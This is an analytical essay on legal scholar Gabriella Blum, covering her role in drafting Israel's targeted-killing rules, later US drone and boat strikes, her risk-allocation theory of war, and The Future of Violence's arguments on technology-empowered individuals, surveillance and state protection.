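# Gabriella Blum on distributed technological threats and accountability for war algorithms

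## Gabriella Blum's path from military lawyer to scholar of technology and violence

Gabriella Blum is an Israeli legal scholar at Harvard Law School who writes on the law of war, counterterrorism and the effect of new technology on violence. She previously spent years advising the Israeli army on whom it could lawfully kill. She later co-wrote two works that deal directly with technology: *The Future of Violence* (2015), with Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution, and a 2016 report with Dustin Lewis and Naz Modirzadeh on who is accountable for algorithms used in war.

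According to her Harvard Law School faculty profile, *Gabriella Blum*, she served for seven years as a senior legal adviser in the International Law Department of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and for another year as a strategy adviser to Israel's National Security Council. She joined Harvard in the fall of 2005 and is now a vice dean and the faculty director of the Program on International Law and Armed Conflict (PILAC). Besides the book with Wittes, her main books are *Islands of Agreement* (2007), on how long-term enemies manage their conflicts, and *Laws, Outlaws, and Terrorists* (2010), written with her Harvard colleague Philip Heymann.

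### War and policing

A state that uses deadly force acts either as a police force or as an army at war, and very different rules apply to each. Blum and Heymann (2010) describe the differences in *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing*.

Policing is based on individual guilt, which a court must establish. Officers may kill a suspect only in narrow circumstances, mainly when he poses an immediate threat or killing him is immediately necessary to save more lives. Otherwise they must arrest him. If bystanders are at risk, officers hold their fire unless they reasonably believe that shooting will reduce innocent deaths. A state has almost no police powers beyond its own borders, so it asks the other government to hand the suspect over.

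International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, limits whom armies may attack and by what means, and its rules depend heavily on whether a person is a combatant or a civilian. An enemy soldier who has not surrendered is a lawful target whether he is fighting, retreating or asleep, and the attacker need not warn him or try to capture him. Armies may not target civilians, but they may carry out an attack that they expect to kill some if the expected harm is not out of proportion to the military gain.

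Terrorism suspects don't fit well under either heading. They wear no uniform, and they join and leave armed groups without any formal step. Targeted killing, in which a state plans the killing of a particular person it considers a threat and does not have in custody, is even harder to classify, because the state chooses him for what he has done, as a prosecutor would, but kills him without a trial, as an army would.

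### The rules Blum's department wrote

The Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising in the occupied West Bank and Gaza, began in September 2000. On December 31 that year, Israeli army snipers shot dead Thabet Thabet, a dentist in the West Bank town of Tulkarm. He was known as a pro-peace figure in the Fatah party, but the Israeli government later described him as a leader of Fatah's armed militia. According to The Intercept's *Extraordinary Measures*, a 2018 profile that draws on interviews with Blum and two former colleagues, the IDF's chief of staff then called the International Law Department. Blum, who was in her mid-twenties, was among the handful of lawyers who worked out whether such a killing could be legal.

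The lawyers did not want to give the army all the powers of war, but they thought the violence had outgrown policing. Daniel Reisner, the department's head, settled on the phrase "armed conflict, short of war". His deputy, Pnina Sharvit Baruch, concedes that it has no legal meaning. Their guidelines came down to three rules:

1. The target must take a direct and active part in hostilities. Membership in an armed group is not enough. In practice, according to The Intercept, the army could target the commander who ordered a suicide bombing but not the technician who built the bomb.
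2. The army may not kill a person whom it could feasibly arrest.
3. The army must make every effort to avoid killing or injuring civilians.

The first rule barred the army from killing people merely for belonging to the other side, as it may kill enemy soldiers. The second came from policing, and Reisner calls it "a total invention". The third is ordinary law of war. Israel's attorney general approved the guidelines without objection.

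Before each strike, as Blum and Heymann describe it, intelligence officers had to identify the target as someone active in terrorism, planners chose the time, place and weapon and considered the danger to bystanders, and a top-level political official signed off. No court or other body outside the government took part.

Two operations in Gaza show how much the third rule left to judgment. In July 2002 an Israeli jet dropped a one-ton bomb on the house of Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing there. It killed him and, by The Intercept's count, 13 civilians, eight of them children. Few Israelis disputed that Shehadeh was a legitimate target, but the other deaths caused an uproar, and 27 air force pilots later declared they would refuse bombing missions in Gaza. About a year after the bombing, the security services learned that Hamas's senior leaders were meeting in one building.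 This time the air force used a much smaller weapon, and all the leaders survived. Avi Dichter, who then ran Israel's internal security service, later said nobody knew how many Israelis had died because of that choice.

### The 2006 ruling and its American use

A human rights group, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, challenged the whole policy in court in early 2002. The Supreme Court of Israel ruled on December 14, 2006, in *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*. The state had argued that the matter was not for judges to decide, and that its targets were "unlawful combatants", a third category beside soldiers and civilians. The court rejected both arguments. It agreed that Israel was in an armed conflict with the militant groups, but held that their members were civilians, who lose their protection from attack only "for such time" as they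 take a direct part in hostilities.

So everything depended on what counts as direct, and for how long. People who carry weapons to or from an attack take a direct part, and so do those who plan attacks, order them or recruit others to carry them out. People who sell the group food, give it money or provide general logistical help do not. Someone who fights once and then breaks away regains his protection. Someone who joins an armed group and commits a chain of attacks does not regain it during the rests in between, because the judges wanted no "revolving door" through which a fighter could step back into safety after each attack. Between those two cases they saw a wide gray area, and there they set four conditions:

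- The army needs strong, carefully verified information about who the target is and what he does, and it carries a heavy burden of proof.
- It must use the least harmful means available. If soldiers can arrest the person without too great a risk to their own lives, they must.
- After each attack, an independent investigation must check the identification of the target and the circumstances of the strike. In suitable cases the state should compensate innocent victims.
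- The expected harm to civilians must not be disproportionate. Troops may shoot a sniper on his porch even if a passerby might be hurt; they may not bomb the building from the air and hit scores of residents.

The court therefore declined to call targeted killing lawful or unlawful in general. The legality of each strike depends on its facts, and judges may in some cases review the investigators' findings.

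It is hard to tell how much the ruling restrained anyone. The resulting review committee still existed in 2018, but The Intercept notes that its decisions are secret. Blum and Heymann cite a newspaper report that civilians made up only 2 to 3 percent of those hurt in 2007, far below the level when the case began. They also acknowledge that in the Gaza war of 2008, Israeli forces struck many Hamas members who might not have met the court's tests. They suggest that the fighting by then looked more like a conventional war.

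The United States at first opposed the Israeli policy, and in July 2001 its ambassador to Israel condemned the strikes as extrajudicial killings. After the attacks of September 11, the Bush administration adopted a much broader form of the war model, which treated suspects as unlawful combatants and had no geographical limit. A 2010 Justice Department memo then used the Israeli reasoning to defend the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and jihadist propagandist in Yemen. The memo quoted the Supreme Court of Israel's statement that arrest, investigation and trial "are not means which can always be used", which The Intercept wrongly credits to Blum's department. In the court's ruling, those words qualify a duty to arrest where possible. The court was writing about territory that Israel's army occupied or could enter. The United States had no such presence in Yemen, so the court's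 exception became the normal case. A drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. The next year Attorney General Eric Holder defended such strikes in terms close to the Israeli rules: an imminent threat, no feasible capture, and respect for the law of war.

### Blum's assessment in 2018

Blum said of the legal advice in her interview with The Intercept, "I don't regret those decisions," although the headline of its profile ended "She Has Regrets." Asked whether she felt personally responsible, she said no. She said the department had given the right answers to a real problem, and that killing someone is right if he poses a direct threat and nothing else will stop him.

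Blum objected to how the tactic came to be used, and was most troubled that "the exception has exceeded its logic". The lawyers had meant it for rare use against the most senior people when no alternative existed, and she no longer thought governments used it that way. She doubted that many of the dead had been as close to an attack as the rules required, and thought it obvious that they had not been, given the scale of the American strikes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had by then counted at least 850 of these in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. She partly blamed legal approval itself, since commanders who hear that something is lawful see little reason to hold back. She wavered about her own part in this, saying, "I don't feel responsible for that. Even though I'm sure I am." Then she took it back and said that it did not weigh on her morally.

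"Regrets" is therefore too strong, at least for the advice. Blum had already voiced the worry eight years earlier, when she and Heymann warned, in nearly the same words, that "exceptional measures tend to exceed their logic", partly because killing a suspect is often simpler than years of litigation over detention and trial. They still thought the tactic could be lawful, and wanted limits much like the Israeli court's, with capture by the host country as the first resort, though they saw no role for judges in approving strikes beforehand.

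In 2018 Blum also expected the range of targets to widen, and mentioned drug traffickers in Afghanistan and cartel leaders in Mexico. The American military has since attacked alleged traffickers at sea. *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law, traces the campaign from its first strike on September 2, 2025. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the smugglers were "unlawful combatants", the category that Israel's court had refused to recognize. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) counted at least 81 vessels destroyed by December 1, 2026, in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249 people*.

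These strikes do not appear to satisfy the rules that Blum helped write. Pentagon officials told Congress that they needed to show only a connection to a designated group, even one three steps removed from a known member. Arrest is also plainly feasible, since the Coast Guard has long stopped such boats and detained their crews, and continued to do so during the campaign. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that interdiction does not work. The administration maintains that the strikes are lawful, but according to the case report, international lawyers outside the administration overwhelmingly disagree.

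In *The Individualization of War*, Blum (2014) argued that the law of war had come to resemble the rules for police, with the welfare of individuals at its center. She welcomed the humanitarian gains but saw dangers, including that people would start to imagine policing as war and that states would commit more aggressive acts "short of war" against targets around the world. Yet in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, Blum (2017) proposed extending police-like restraints to ordinary battle. She argued that an army should consider whether an enemy soldier actually poses a threat and use the least harmful means against him. The two positions are compatible only if states adopt the restraints of policing without also claiming a license to use military force wherever they see a criminal.

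### War as the allocation of risk

These judgments rest on a more general idea that Blum worked out with the Georgetown philosopher and lawyer David Luban. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2014) ask when a state that began a just war must stop fighting. President George W. Bush had pledged in 2001 that the war on terror would go on until every terrorist group of global reach was defeated. Blum and Luban argue that no state may fight on those terms.

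A state that fights in self-defense lowers the risk to its own people by raising it for others, many of them innocent. If states had a right to zero risk, nothing would justify limits on preventive war or any rule of war that hinders military need. So there must be a level of risk at which a state has to stop. Blum and Luban consider three candidates. The first is the risk the country lived with before the war, which President Barack Obama seemed to have in mind in a 2013 speech. They object that a bare fact about the past has no moral weight. The second is the risk that people find bearable. But the Congolese have had to learn to bear far more risk than the Swiss, and it would be repugnant to hold them to that level.

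They settle on "morally legitimate bearable risk", which is roughly the danger people would accept as part of a decent life if they did not know which country they would live in. A state that has reached that level may not lower its risk further by shifting it onto innocent outsiders. A very safe country therefore has no right to preserve that safety through military action that makes life unbearable for bystanders elsewhere.

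Blum and Luban leave fault out of their standard, even though a country may face danger because it has wronged its enemy. They argue that warring parties, such as India and Pakistan over Kashmir, will never agree on who wronged whom, and that a rule for ending wars is useless if someone must settle that first. The vagueness of the standard is a bigger problem. They do not carry out the thought experiment or give a ratio for weighing citizens' lives against foreigners', so a frightened government can always insist that its own risk is still unbearable. They partly address this by comparing dangers, citing estimates that an American's yearly risk of death is about one in 3.5 million from terrorism and one in 8,000 from homicide. The public may reasonably fear terrorism more, but a very large gap in the risks it will tolerate suggests that something has gone wrong, especially when reducing the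 risk of terrorism harms foreigners.

Blum expressed the same view to The Intercept, calling targeted killing "an exercise in risk-shifting" in which the United States makes itself safer, possibly by putting people in Yemen at greater risk. She said every country has to accept some risk, and there must be a limit to what it may do to others to reduce its own.

Drones made this kind of killing routine. In a Harvard Law School article on her essay "Invisible Threats", Blum traces her interest in technology and violence to the first drone killings of the early 2000s. Military aircraft had stayed in the hands of states, but she noted that drones are available to everyone and that "there is just no way to contain the technology."

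## How technology lets individuals threaten many people

Blum's worry about drones that nobody can contain led her to write the essay *Invisible Threats*. In it, Blum (2012) considered what would happen to violence, and to the laws that regulate it, once anyone could buy a tiny lethal robot. The essay was part of a larger project with Wittes that became *The Future of Violence*.

### A spider in the shower

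The essay opens with four versions of a story about someone who finds a spider in the shower. Wittes (2012) reprinted all four in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*. In two of them the spider is real, harmless in one and venomous in the other. In the third it is a surveillance drone that a neighbor, annoyed by a noisy dog, bought for $49.95 and is monitoring on her phone in a sports bar. In the fourth it is an assassin drone that a business rival bought from a bankrupt military contractor. The rival is on vacation in Provence while the drone checks the victim's identity against a commercial DNA database, injects an undetectable poison, leaves under the bedroom door and destroys itself.

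Blum argues that three features of such weapons make violence easier and more tempting: proliferation, remoteness and concealment.

Proliferation means that many people can get a weapon. An attacker needs only money and a seller, not an army or a laboratory. When Blum wrote, a drone the size of a cereal box cost about $300. It had a camera, and an untrained person could fly it with a phone. Researchers at Cornell had 3-D printed wing parts for a much smaller drone, and Blum expected people to download designs and build such machines at home.

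Attacking remotely spares people both the danger and the discomfort of being at the scene. Blum made the point about discomfort at the book's launch (Brookings, *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age*, 2015). She said it takes a particular kind of person to walk up to someone and assault them, but technology also enables attacks by people who could never do that but can click on a computer. Her example was Luis Mijangos, a hacker in Southern California who used malware to take over the webcams of women and girls and then blackmailed them with the pictures. The FBI estimated that he had more than 200 victims, about half of them underage. Blum, who had never met him, guessed that he might not have been comfortable as an ordinary Peeping Tom.

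Concealment weakens the fear of punishment. If the police find neither the drone nor the poison, they have no crime to investigate, let alone a suspect. Proliferation also weakens this fear, because once anyone can buy a weapon, investigators can no longer narrow the suspects to a few governments that own it.

Blum called weapons with all three features "perfect weapons". She told Harvard Law School that civilization in its present form would more or less end if people could kill whomever they liked, at any distance, and never be caught. But concealment is harder than the story suggests. The rival would probably leave records when he bought the drone and searched the DNA database. Mijangos also worked from a distance, and he went to prison. Blum acknowledged that the small drones of 2012 struggled to stay in the air for long with anything on board, and she attributed the date of 2030 for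 working insect-sized drones to "uncertain estimates".

### Attack, vulnerability and defense

Wittes came to the subject while teaching himself about cybersecurity, when someone asked him to write a paper on biosecurity. He found that experts in the two fields were having the same debate without noticing each other. Both groups worried that more and more people could launch devastating attacks, that victims would struggle to identify the attacker, and that borders gave no protection. He suspected that any technology that gives individuals great power would raise the same problems.

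In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum (2015) developed that suspicion into a theory of security. They describe a world of "many-to-many threats", in which any person, group or state can attack any other from anywhere. At the book's launch, Wittes said that we were not quite living in that world yet but were heading there rather fast. The argument has three steps.

First, technology spreads the power to attack. Wittes and Blum call technologies that give ordinary people powers once held by states "technologies of mass empowerment", and they concentrate on networked computers, biotechnology and robotics. In *Innovation's Darker Future*, Wittes (2010) contrasts biotechnology with nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb in secret and kept control of the knowledge and the materials, which are scarce and expensive. Biotechnology was developed openly, for medicine and farming, and its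 materials are neither scarce nor expensive. It also improved quickly. In 2002, one team synthesized the polio virus after three years of work. The next year, another group built a viral genome of similar length in two weeks.

A government can't simply ban the dangerous uses of a technology, because the same research often serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. The Daily Beast's *Will You Be Murdered By a Robot?* (2015) cites the book's account of a 2011 dispute among scientists over experiments that made bird flu more contagious. Some thought publishing the work would help terrorists, while others thought such a strain might arise naturally anyway and researchers needed a head start on a cure. Both sides had a point. Drones pose a similar problem because they can drop bombs but also deliver medicine to remote places.

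Second, vulnerability spreads because people depend on the same technologies that attackers use. People bank, travel and get their electricity through networks, and companies they have never visited store their data. Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People* gives the book's example of driverless cars, where someone could tamper with the control systems to cause mass crashes. Blum estimated at the launch that a country that once had to guard against 192 others now also faces hundreds of thousands of companies and organizations and seven billion people. She added that this was "a very extreme view", meant to show where the trend led.

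In a smaller, real case from the book, a hacker who called himself OxOmar posted the details of tens of thousands of Israeli credit card holders online in December 2011. His group also attacked the websites of an airline and the stock exchange. The usual account is that he was a 19-year-old Saudi working from an internet café in Mexico, though nobody is sure.

Third, defense spreads to companies and individuals. The book opens with three real events, each with one fact changed. In one, somebody blows up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig on purpose. Federal officials did suspect sabotage for a while after the 2010 explosion. Had they been right, it would have been the worst attack on the United States since September 11, and BP would still have had to defend the coast. By Wittes's account, the company did the physical work while officials graded it like judges at a skating contest. When somebody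 flooded his own website, Lawfare, with traffic to shut it down, the attack was too small to interest the police, so he paid the security company Cloudflare for protection. He said he loved the company and bitterly resented having to pay it.

Wittes and Blum find precedents for today's private defense in the War of 1812, when the American government authorized private attacks on British ships, and in the early railroads, which hired their own guards against robbers. In their view, more people now have a part in defense, and Blum describes each person as "naked, vulnerable, menacing, and essential".

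Much of this vocabulary is older than the book, and some of it is clearly Wittes's. His 2010 paper uses "technologies of mass empowerment" in its subtitle and includes the book's scenario of a graduate student who secretly recreates smallpox. "Platform security" and "hostile symbiosis", two phrases about liberty and surveillance, appear in the title of his 2011 paper, Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance*. The killer spider is Blum's. "Many-to-many" is harder to attribute because Wittes (2013), in *Hoover Task Force Short Essay #2*, used it in a title under his name alone when he and Blum were already writing the book together. Both had separately borrowed the image of people with nuclear weapons in their pockets from the political scientist James Fearon.

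### The strain on Hobbes's bargain

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people obey a state because it protects them. They hand over the use of force to a sovereign, which he called Leviathan, and it keeps them safe from one another and from foreign enemies. Later liberal thinkers wanted limits on the sovereign but kept the idea of this exchange. As Wittes and Blum describe it, people surrender some of their liberty so that the liberty they keep is worth having. If the state can no longer protect them, they have given up that liberty for nothing, and the state's claim to obedience weakens.

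States have always failed to stop some crimes, so a rise in crime would not be enough to support Blum and Wittes's argument. They give several reasons to think that the threat from individuals using technology is different.

One problem is that the attacker may be out of reach. International law gives a state near-absolute authority inside its borders and very little outside them. That works if each state can police its own territory, but Blum doubts that many can. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Mexico all had some claim to deal with OxOmar, but she said that in practice this was close to none of them having one. Israeli hackers then retaliated on their own by attacking Saudis who had nothing to do with him.

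Wittes wrote in 2010 that governments used to treat other states as strategic threats and individuals as citizens or subjects. If any trained person might start an epidemic, a government also has to treat individuals as strategic threats, which will probably change its relationship with them. Companies have also become parties to the social contract, which used to be between the state and its people. Some of these companies are foreign, and none of them owes protection to people who don't pay. William Galston, a political theorist at Brookings who responded to the book at its launch, thought this was a serious danger. He said that rich people in parts of Latin America rely on private guards and therefore care less and less whether the police protect anyone else.

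Galston accepted that security comes first, but he doubted that the social contract had ever promised so much. He said that no state has had a complete monopoly on force, because none can guarantee its citizens' safety, and that even Hobbes let people defend themselves when the state could not. Blum helped his case by noting that Americans tolerate thousands of homicides a year. If a state can fail that often and keep its citizens' loyalty, attacks by a few more hackers won't end the social contract. Wittes and Blum would need to say how much failure is too much, which is similar to the question Blum and Luban faced of how much risk a country must accept before it stops fighting.

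They do not give up on the state. Galston teased them for a "split personality", since they write in the introduction that technology reduces the power of states over their citizens, and in the conclusion call Leviathan "still the best friend we've got". The two claims are compatible, because a state can protect people less well than it once did and still do it better than any alternative. The book's proposals for surveillance, liability and international policing depend on the state still being the best protector available.

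### Why there is not more violence already

At the Brookings launch, Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked why so few people do terrible things if so many already can. He noted that a Japanese cult with educated members had killed about a dozen people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, while attackers with knives at a Chinese train station had killed some three times as many. In Rwanda, the killers mainly used machetes. Wittes had a story that supported Wizner's point. He had asked a molecular biologist whether an attacker could use a drone to spread anthrax over a stadium, another of the book's opening scenarios, and the biologist laughed and told him that the drone was unnecessary.

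Jim Harper (2015), reviewing *The Future of Violence* for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that a greater capacity for evil does not translate directly into evil done. "Most people are nice," he wrote, and laws and incentives restrain many of the others. He also argued that defenses follow closely behind new dangers. His review began with a headline from Memorial Day 2015 about a drone that had hit two people at a parade. The owner had lost control of the drone, one man had a nick on his neck, and the police report described the owner as very apologetic.

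Wittes partly agreed. He said the most reassuring answer to Wizner is that very few people want to end the world, and even fewer have the training. Those who do are also more likely than most people to do something crazy and get arrested first. Terrorist groups usually have political goals that mass death would ruin, and they tend to copy what has worked before. Suicide bombing went from almost unknown to their preferred method within a few years, after Hezbollah and then Hamas showed that it worked.

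This concession means that the numbers have stayed low more because few people intend harm than because few are capable of it. Spreading the capability can still increase the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million people with the skill to start an epidemic would do so. Among a thousand skilled people there would probably be no one willing, but among ten million there would be about ten. So even if people are as nice as Harper thinks and stay that way, the danger grows as more of them gain the skill, unless defenses improve at the same rate.

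How much harm an individual can do depends largely on the kind of attack. A stolen credit card number does limited damage, and the bank can cancel the card. A contagious disease can spread around the world from one release before anyone knows that an attack has happened. Investigators took a year to establish that a cult had caused a 1984 salmonella outbreak in Oregon. Harper makes an exception for engineered diseases, which he thinks plausibly could do extraordinary damage before society's protections took effect, though he adds that controls on tools and monitoring of researchers already exist or are on the way. He also cites the biological weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg, who argued that loud official worry about such weapons after 2001 had encouraged non-state groups to pursue them.

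Harper would have preferred separate books on separate technologies, and Wizner made a similar complaint. Wizner said that hacking, drones and a plague that ends the species are very different dangers, and that a public that hears about them together will accept measures against hacking that only the plague could justify. Blum agreed that they were very different, and said that she and Wittes had not wanted extinction to dominate the discussion and cared more about the likelier, "mundane" harms. But the theory's most alarming claims come from biology, while most of its actual cases come from computing, and Harper and Wizner are right that evidence about the danger of one technology is weak evidence about the danger of another.

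The Wall Street Journal's reviewer was harsher. In a post for the libertarian magazine Reason, *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket*, the reviewer quoted the book's invitation to imagine "billions of people walking around with nuclear weapons in their pockets", called the exercise "bonkers" and accused Wittes and Blum of "fear-mongering". The Daily Beast's reviewer rejected that charge and praised the book's analysis as realistic. The Journal's reviewer has a point about the image, though. The book presents it as a thought experiment, but in 2010 Wittes had written that it was "probably only a little bit hyperbolic". It exaggerates much more than that, because it leaves out the skill, time and luck that a real attack would take.

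Galston's main objection was that technology also strengthens the defenders of order, though often a little later than the people who disturb it. Once governments catch up, he said, the old balance returns. He pointed to Egypt, where the old order was back four years after the protests that people had called a Facebook revolution, and to China, where dissidents told him they had lost control of the internet to the government. Pringle, reviewing *The Future of Violence* for an American military journal, drew a similar possibility from the book, that technology may produce "super-empowered states" alongside super-empowered individuals.

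Blum had made much the same point before Galston spoke, telling the audience that states may be the biggest winners of the technological revolution and that who gains more in the arms race is an open question. Her remark makes the thesis more modest than the book's slogans. It also exposes a weakness in Galston's examples, because a government that can censor the internet and defeat protesters has gained power over its citizens without necessarily protecting them from a hacker abroad. Hobbes's bargain depends on protection, and a state could grow much stronger without protecting its citizens any better. Even if the balance eventually returns, a single epidemic could do its damage in the meantime.

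### Attacks by small actors since the book

Wittes's 2010 paper allows a rough test of its biological prediction, because he set the smallpox scenario in 2025, by which time he expected such laboratory work to be commonplace. He wrote that by then, "if not far sooner", societies would probably have to confront the power of individuals to cause epidemics. No attack like the one he described occurred in 2025. That supports Harper's view of how much evil people actually do. It is much weaker evidence about how many people could carry out such an attack, because if only a handful of people in the world wanted to, decades might pass without one even if thousands were able to.

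Drones are better evidence for Wittes and Blum. In 2015 Blum noted that Hezbollah was using drones or trying to, and that Hamas and its sympathizers were turning to cyberattacks. She said none of this had been very harmful yet, but she expected that to change. The Brooklyn Rail's *From Car Bomb to Drone* (2026) cites the writer Mike Davis, who in 2007 called the car bomb "the poor man's air force", and observes that this air force now literally flies. Insurgents now have a means of attack that only states once had, as Blum predicted.

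The comparison with the car bomb also supports Galston, because weak groups had a cheap and terrible weapon long before they had drones, and states survived it. Hezbollah is effectively an army, and it got some of its drones from Iran. Its use of them shows power spreading from states to organized groups, sometimes with a state's help, but is weak evidence that power is spreading to individuals such as a lone businessman in Provence.

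Six years after the book appeared, Kathryn Urban wrote in American University's *Book Review* that its cases of online sexual blackmail already seemed "almost pedestrian". That fits Wittes and Blum's first step, the spread of the power to attack, but one reviewer's impression doesn't show how many attacks there are.

Harper's point about defenses has some support here too, since Wittes could buy protection from Cloudflare when somebody attacked his website. But such defenses work only where somebody has installed them, which is mostly up to the companies and individuals Wittes and Blum describe in their third step.

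## How states could respond with surveillance, liability rules and cross-border policing

Wittes expected *The Future of Violence* to end with a list of policies. He told the audience at the Brookings launch that Blum kept raising questions about jurisdiction he had never thought much about, and that the more they questioned each other, the fewer policy answers they had. The book still recommends more surveillance, new duties for manufacturers and closer policing across borders. Pringle, the military reviewer, found practical solutions in it, but Richard Austin, who reviewed it for a computer security newsletter, thought it set out options without prescribing any, though he also disagreed with many of its proposals.

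### Liberty and security

The case for more surveillance starts by rejecting the common view that a government can increase liberty or security only by reducing the other. Wittes said at the launch that if this view were right, Somalia should be the freest country in the world, because it is the least governed and least secure, and North Korea should be the safest.

He had worked out most of this argument alone in his 2011 paper for the Brookings Institution, where he listed Blum among the people who still talked about balance. In their 2010 book, she and Heymann had called the tension between security and liberal values "contrived or misconceived" in most cases, yet they ended by arguing "for balance and reason".

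In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Wittes reinterprets Benjamin Franklin's warning against trading essential liberty for a little temporary safety. Franklin apparently wrote it in 1755, during a dispute over who should pay to defend the Pennsylvania frontier. The colonial assembly wanted to tax the lands of the Penn family, which ruled from afar, and the governor kept vetoing the tax. The liberty Franklin meant was the assembly's right to govern itself, including by raising money for defense. He therefore saw the colonists' liberty and their security as aligned.

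Wittes replaces the image of a scale with "hostile symbiosis", a phrase from a 1929 biology treatise by Julian Huxley, H. G. Wells and Wells's son. They applied it to the tissues of a body, which depend on one another but will each take advantage of the rest if they can. Similarly, people can't enjoy either liberty or security without some of the other, though too much of one can threaten the other.

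Wittes also asks whose liberty and whose security a measure affects. Catching a serial rapist makes him less free and less safe, but makes the people he might have attacked freer and safer. Nobody in that example trades their own liberty for their own security. The choice is harder when the police only suspect a man, because they may be wrong about him. Wittes accepts that such cases require balancing, but he thinks the balance is between different people, each with an interest in both liberty and security.

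This argument works better against the crude version of the scale between liberty and security than against the version its best defenders hold. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors whom Wittes cites, claim only that a trade-off appears once a government has used up the measures that improve both. Somalia and North Korea are nowhere near that point, so they don't show whether the United States has reached it. Wizner praised the book's discussion of balance but still thought some conflicts between liberty and security were real.

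### Watching the platform

Wittes and Blum apply the argument to platforms, the shared systems that many people depend on and attackers can also use. A reviewer for the Stanford Social Innovation Review retells their historical example, the Roman road network. The empire built some 50,000 miles of roads, which carried troops and trade but also gave bandits more people to rob. After the assassination of Julius Caesar, banditry made parts of the network almost impassable. Rome restored order within a year by policing the roads with sentries, searches and executions, but the campaign was brutal and is not much of a model for a democracy.

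The modern examples are gentler. Americans used the mail less during the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Postal Service began scanning letters for spores. The scanners single out a package only when they detect something. The Daily Beast agreed that this improves safety without meaningfully reducing privacy. Airport screening is much more intrusive, and Wittes notes that screeners touch passengers in ways that might elsewhere lead to prosecution. Most people put up with it because they want to fly safely. Credit card companies monitor purchases for fraud, and their customers are usually grateful.

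Blum told Harvard Law School that all of this is surveillance, whether or not people call it that. Wittes's 2011 paper gives four conditions under which people tend to feel that such surveillance makes them freer:

1. It watches everyone who uses the platform and does not target particular people.
2. Its purpose is to prevent attacks on the platform. It may lead to an arrest, but it does not exist to build criminal cases.
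3. It does not discriminate against any group.
4. The intrusion is in proportion to the threat.

Blum's own conditions are similar but less detailed. She and Wittes want more surveillance as long as it has checks and balances, and she gives the example of a guarantee that it will not discriminate.

The fourth condition is the weakest, because Wittes ties it to what the public believes. People who think the danger to air travel is real mind airport screening less than people who think the danger is exaggerated. A badly frightened public could therefore approve of almost anything, which is what Wizner feared when he objected to discussing hackers and plagues together.

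The card companies are also an imperfect precedent, because a customer who dislikes the monitoring can change banks, and a bank can't arrest him. The same objection applies more strongly to metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. Wittes and Blum argue that law enforcement should be able to gather it, according to Pringle's review. Bulk collection might meet the first condition, since it covers everyone, but searching the records for suspects violates the second. Anthrax scanning can't justify such searches, because a scanner keeps no record of anyone's letters.

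### Big Brother and the Little Brothers

Blum prefers government surveillance partly because she fears private actors more than the state. She told Harvard Law School that she was comfortable with it, within bounds, if it protected her from "lots of Little Brothers with far less accountability than democratic government has". At the launch she gave the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, a "free pass" to read all her emails, and said she worried more about her colleagues reading them or teenagers hacking her account. She added that some of the Little Brothers, among which she counted corporations, are becoming very big.

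She did not claim everyone should feel the same way, and called it a matter of personal sensibility. She also thought John Locke, who wanted limits on the sovereign, had understood the danger from government better than Hobbes.

Her comparison is reasonable within limits, because voters can remove a government and judges can restrain it, while a victim may never learn a hacker's name. But accountability requires somebody to know what the government is doing, and intelligence agencies do much of their work in secret. It also matters whether the surveillance stops the Little Brothers, since the NSA could read all of Blum's emails without preventing any of her colleagues from reading them too.

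Surveillance of foreigners is also a problem because they can't vote out the government that watches them. Blum doubted that the United States could keep disregarding the privacy of Germans or Argentinians, but she did not say what it owed them.

### Wizner's objection

Wizner agreed that security and privacy are not simple opposites. He thought the real conflict might be between security and surveillance, because governments sometimes weaken communications systems in order to spy through them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had shown that American and British agencies exploited flaws in such systems and created new ones. Hackers and foreign governments can use the same flaws.

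He cited Richard Clarke, a cybersecurity expert on the president's NSA review panel, who had testified that protecting American systems from China mattered more than being able to break into China's. He also described an exchange between a Yahoo executive and the NSA's director, who wanted companies to build a way in for lawful investigations. The executive asked what Yahoo should do when China presented its own warrant.

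The argument about platforms in *The Future of Violence* answers part of Wizner's objection. The book justifies surveillance as a way to make a platform safe, so surveillance that makes the platform easier to attack fails the book's own test. On that point, Wizner is mostly applying Wittes and Blum's principle strictly rather than refuting it.

But the principle doesn't settle what to do when the police have a warrant for messages that a company has made unreadable even to itself. The police are investigating a person, but giving them access weakens everyone else's protection. Wizner thought there were valid arguments on both sides. Wittes's 2011 paper compares anthrax scanning to sensors that would check internet traffic for malicious code. This raises a similar problem, because a sensor can't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic unless somebody decrypts it first.

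Wizner instead proposed resilience, which meant admitting publicly that some threats are survivable and that no government can eliminate them. Cars then killed at least 30,000 Americans a year. He said the country could cut that to about 2,000 with automatic speeding tickets and a breathalyzer in every ignition, but had probably been right to decide that the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He wanted people to talk about terrorism in the same way. Blum had made a similar point in Harvard Law School's *A Clear and Future Danger*, saying that people will have to meet some of the threat from technology and get used to the part they can't handle. Resilience is a sensible response to stolen credit cards and most terrorism, but it would be a poor response to an engineered epidemic.

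### Safer products and liable makers

Apart from surveillance, which is meant to find attackers, the book's domestic remedies would make technology harder to misuse. At the book's launch, Wittes contrasted how American law treats guns and cars. The Constitution protects a right to own guns, while a driver needs a license and an insured, registered vehicle that others can identify from a distance, and may have to pay for any damage. Guns and cars are both useful and dangerous, so the law does not have to treat every new machine as it treats guns.

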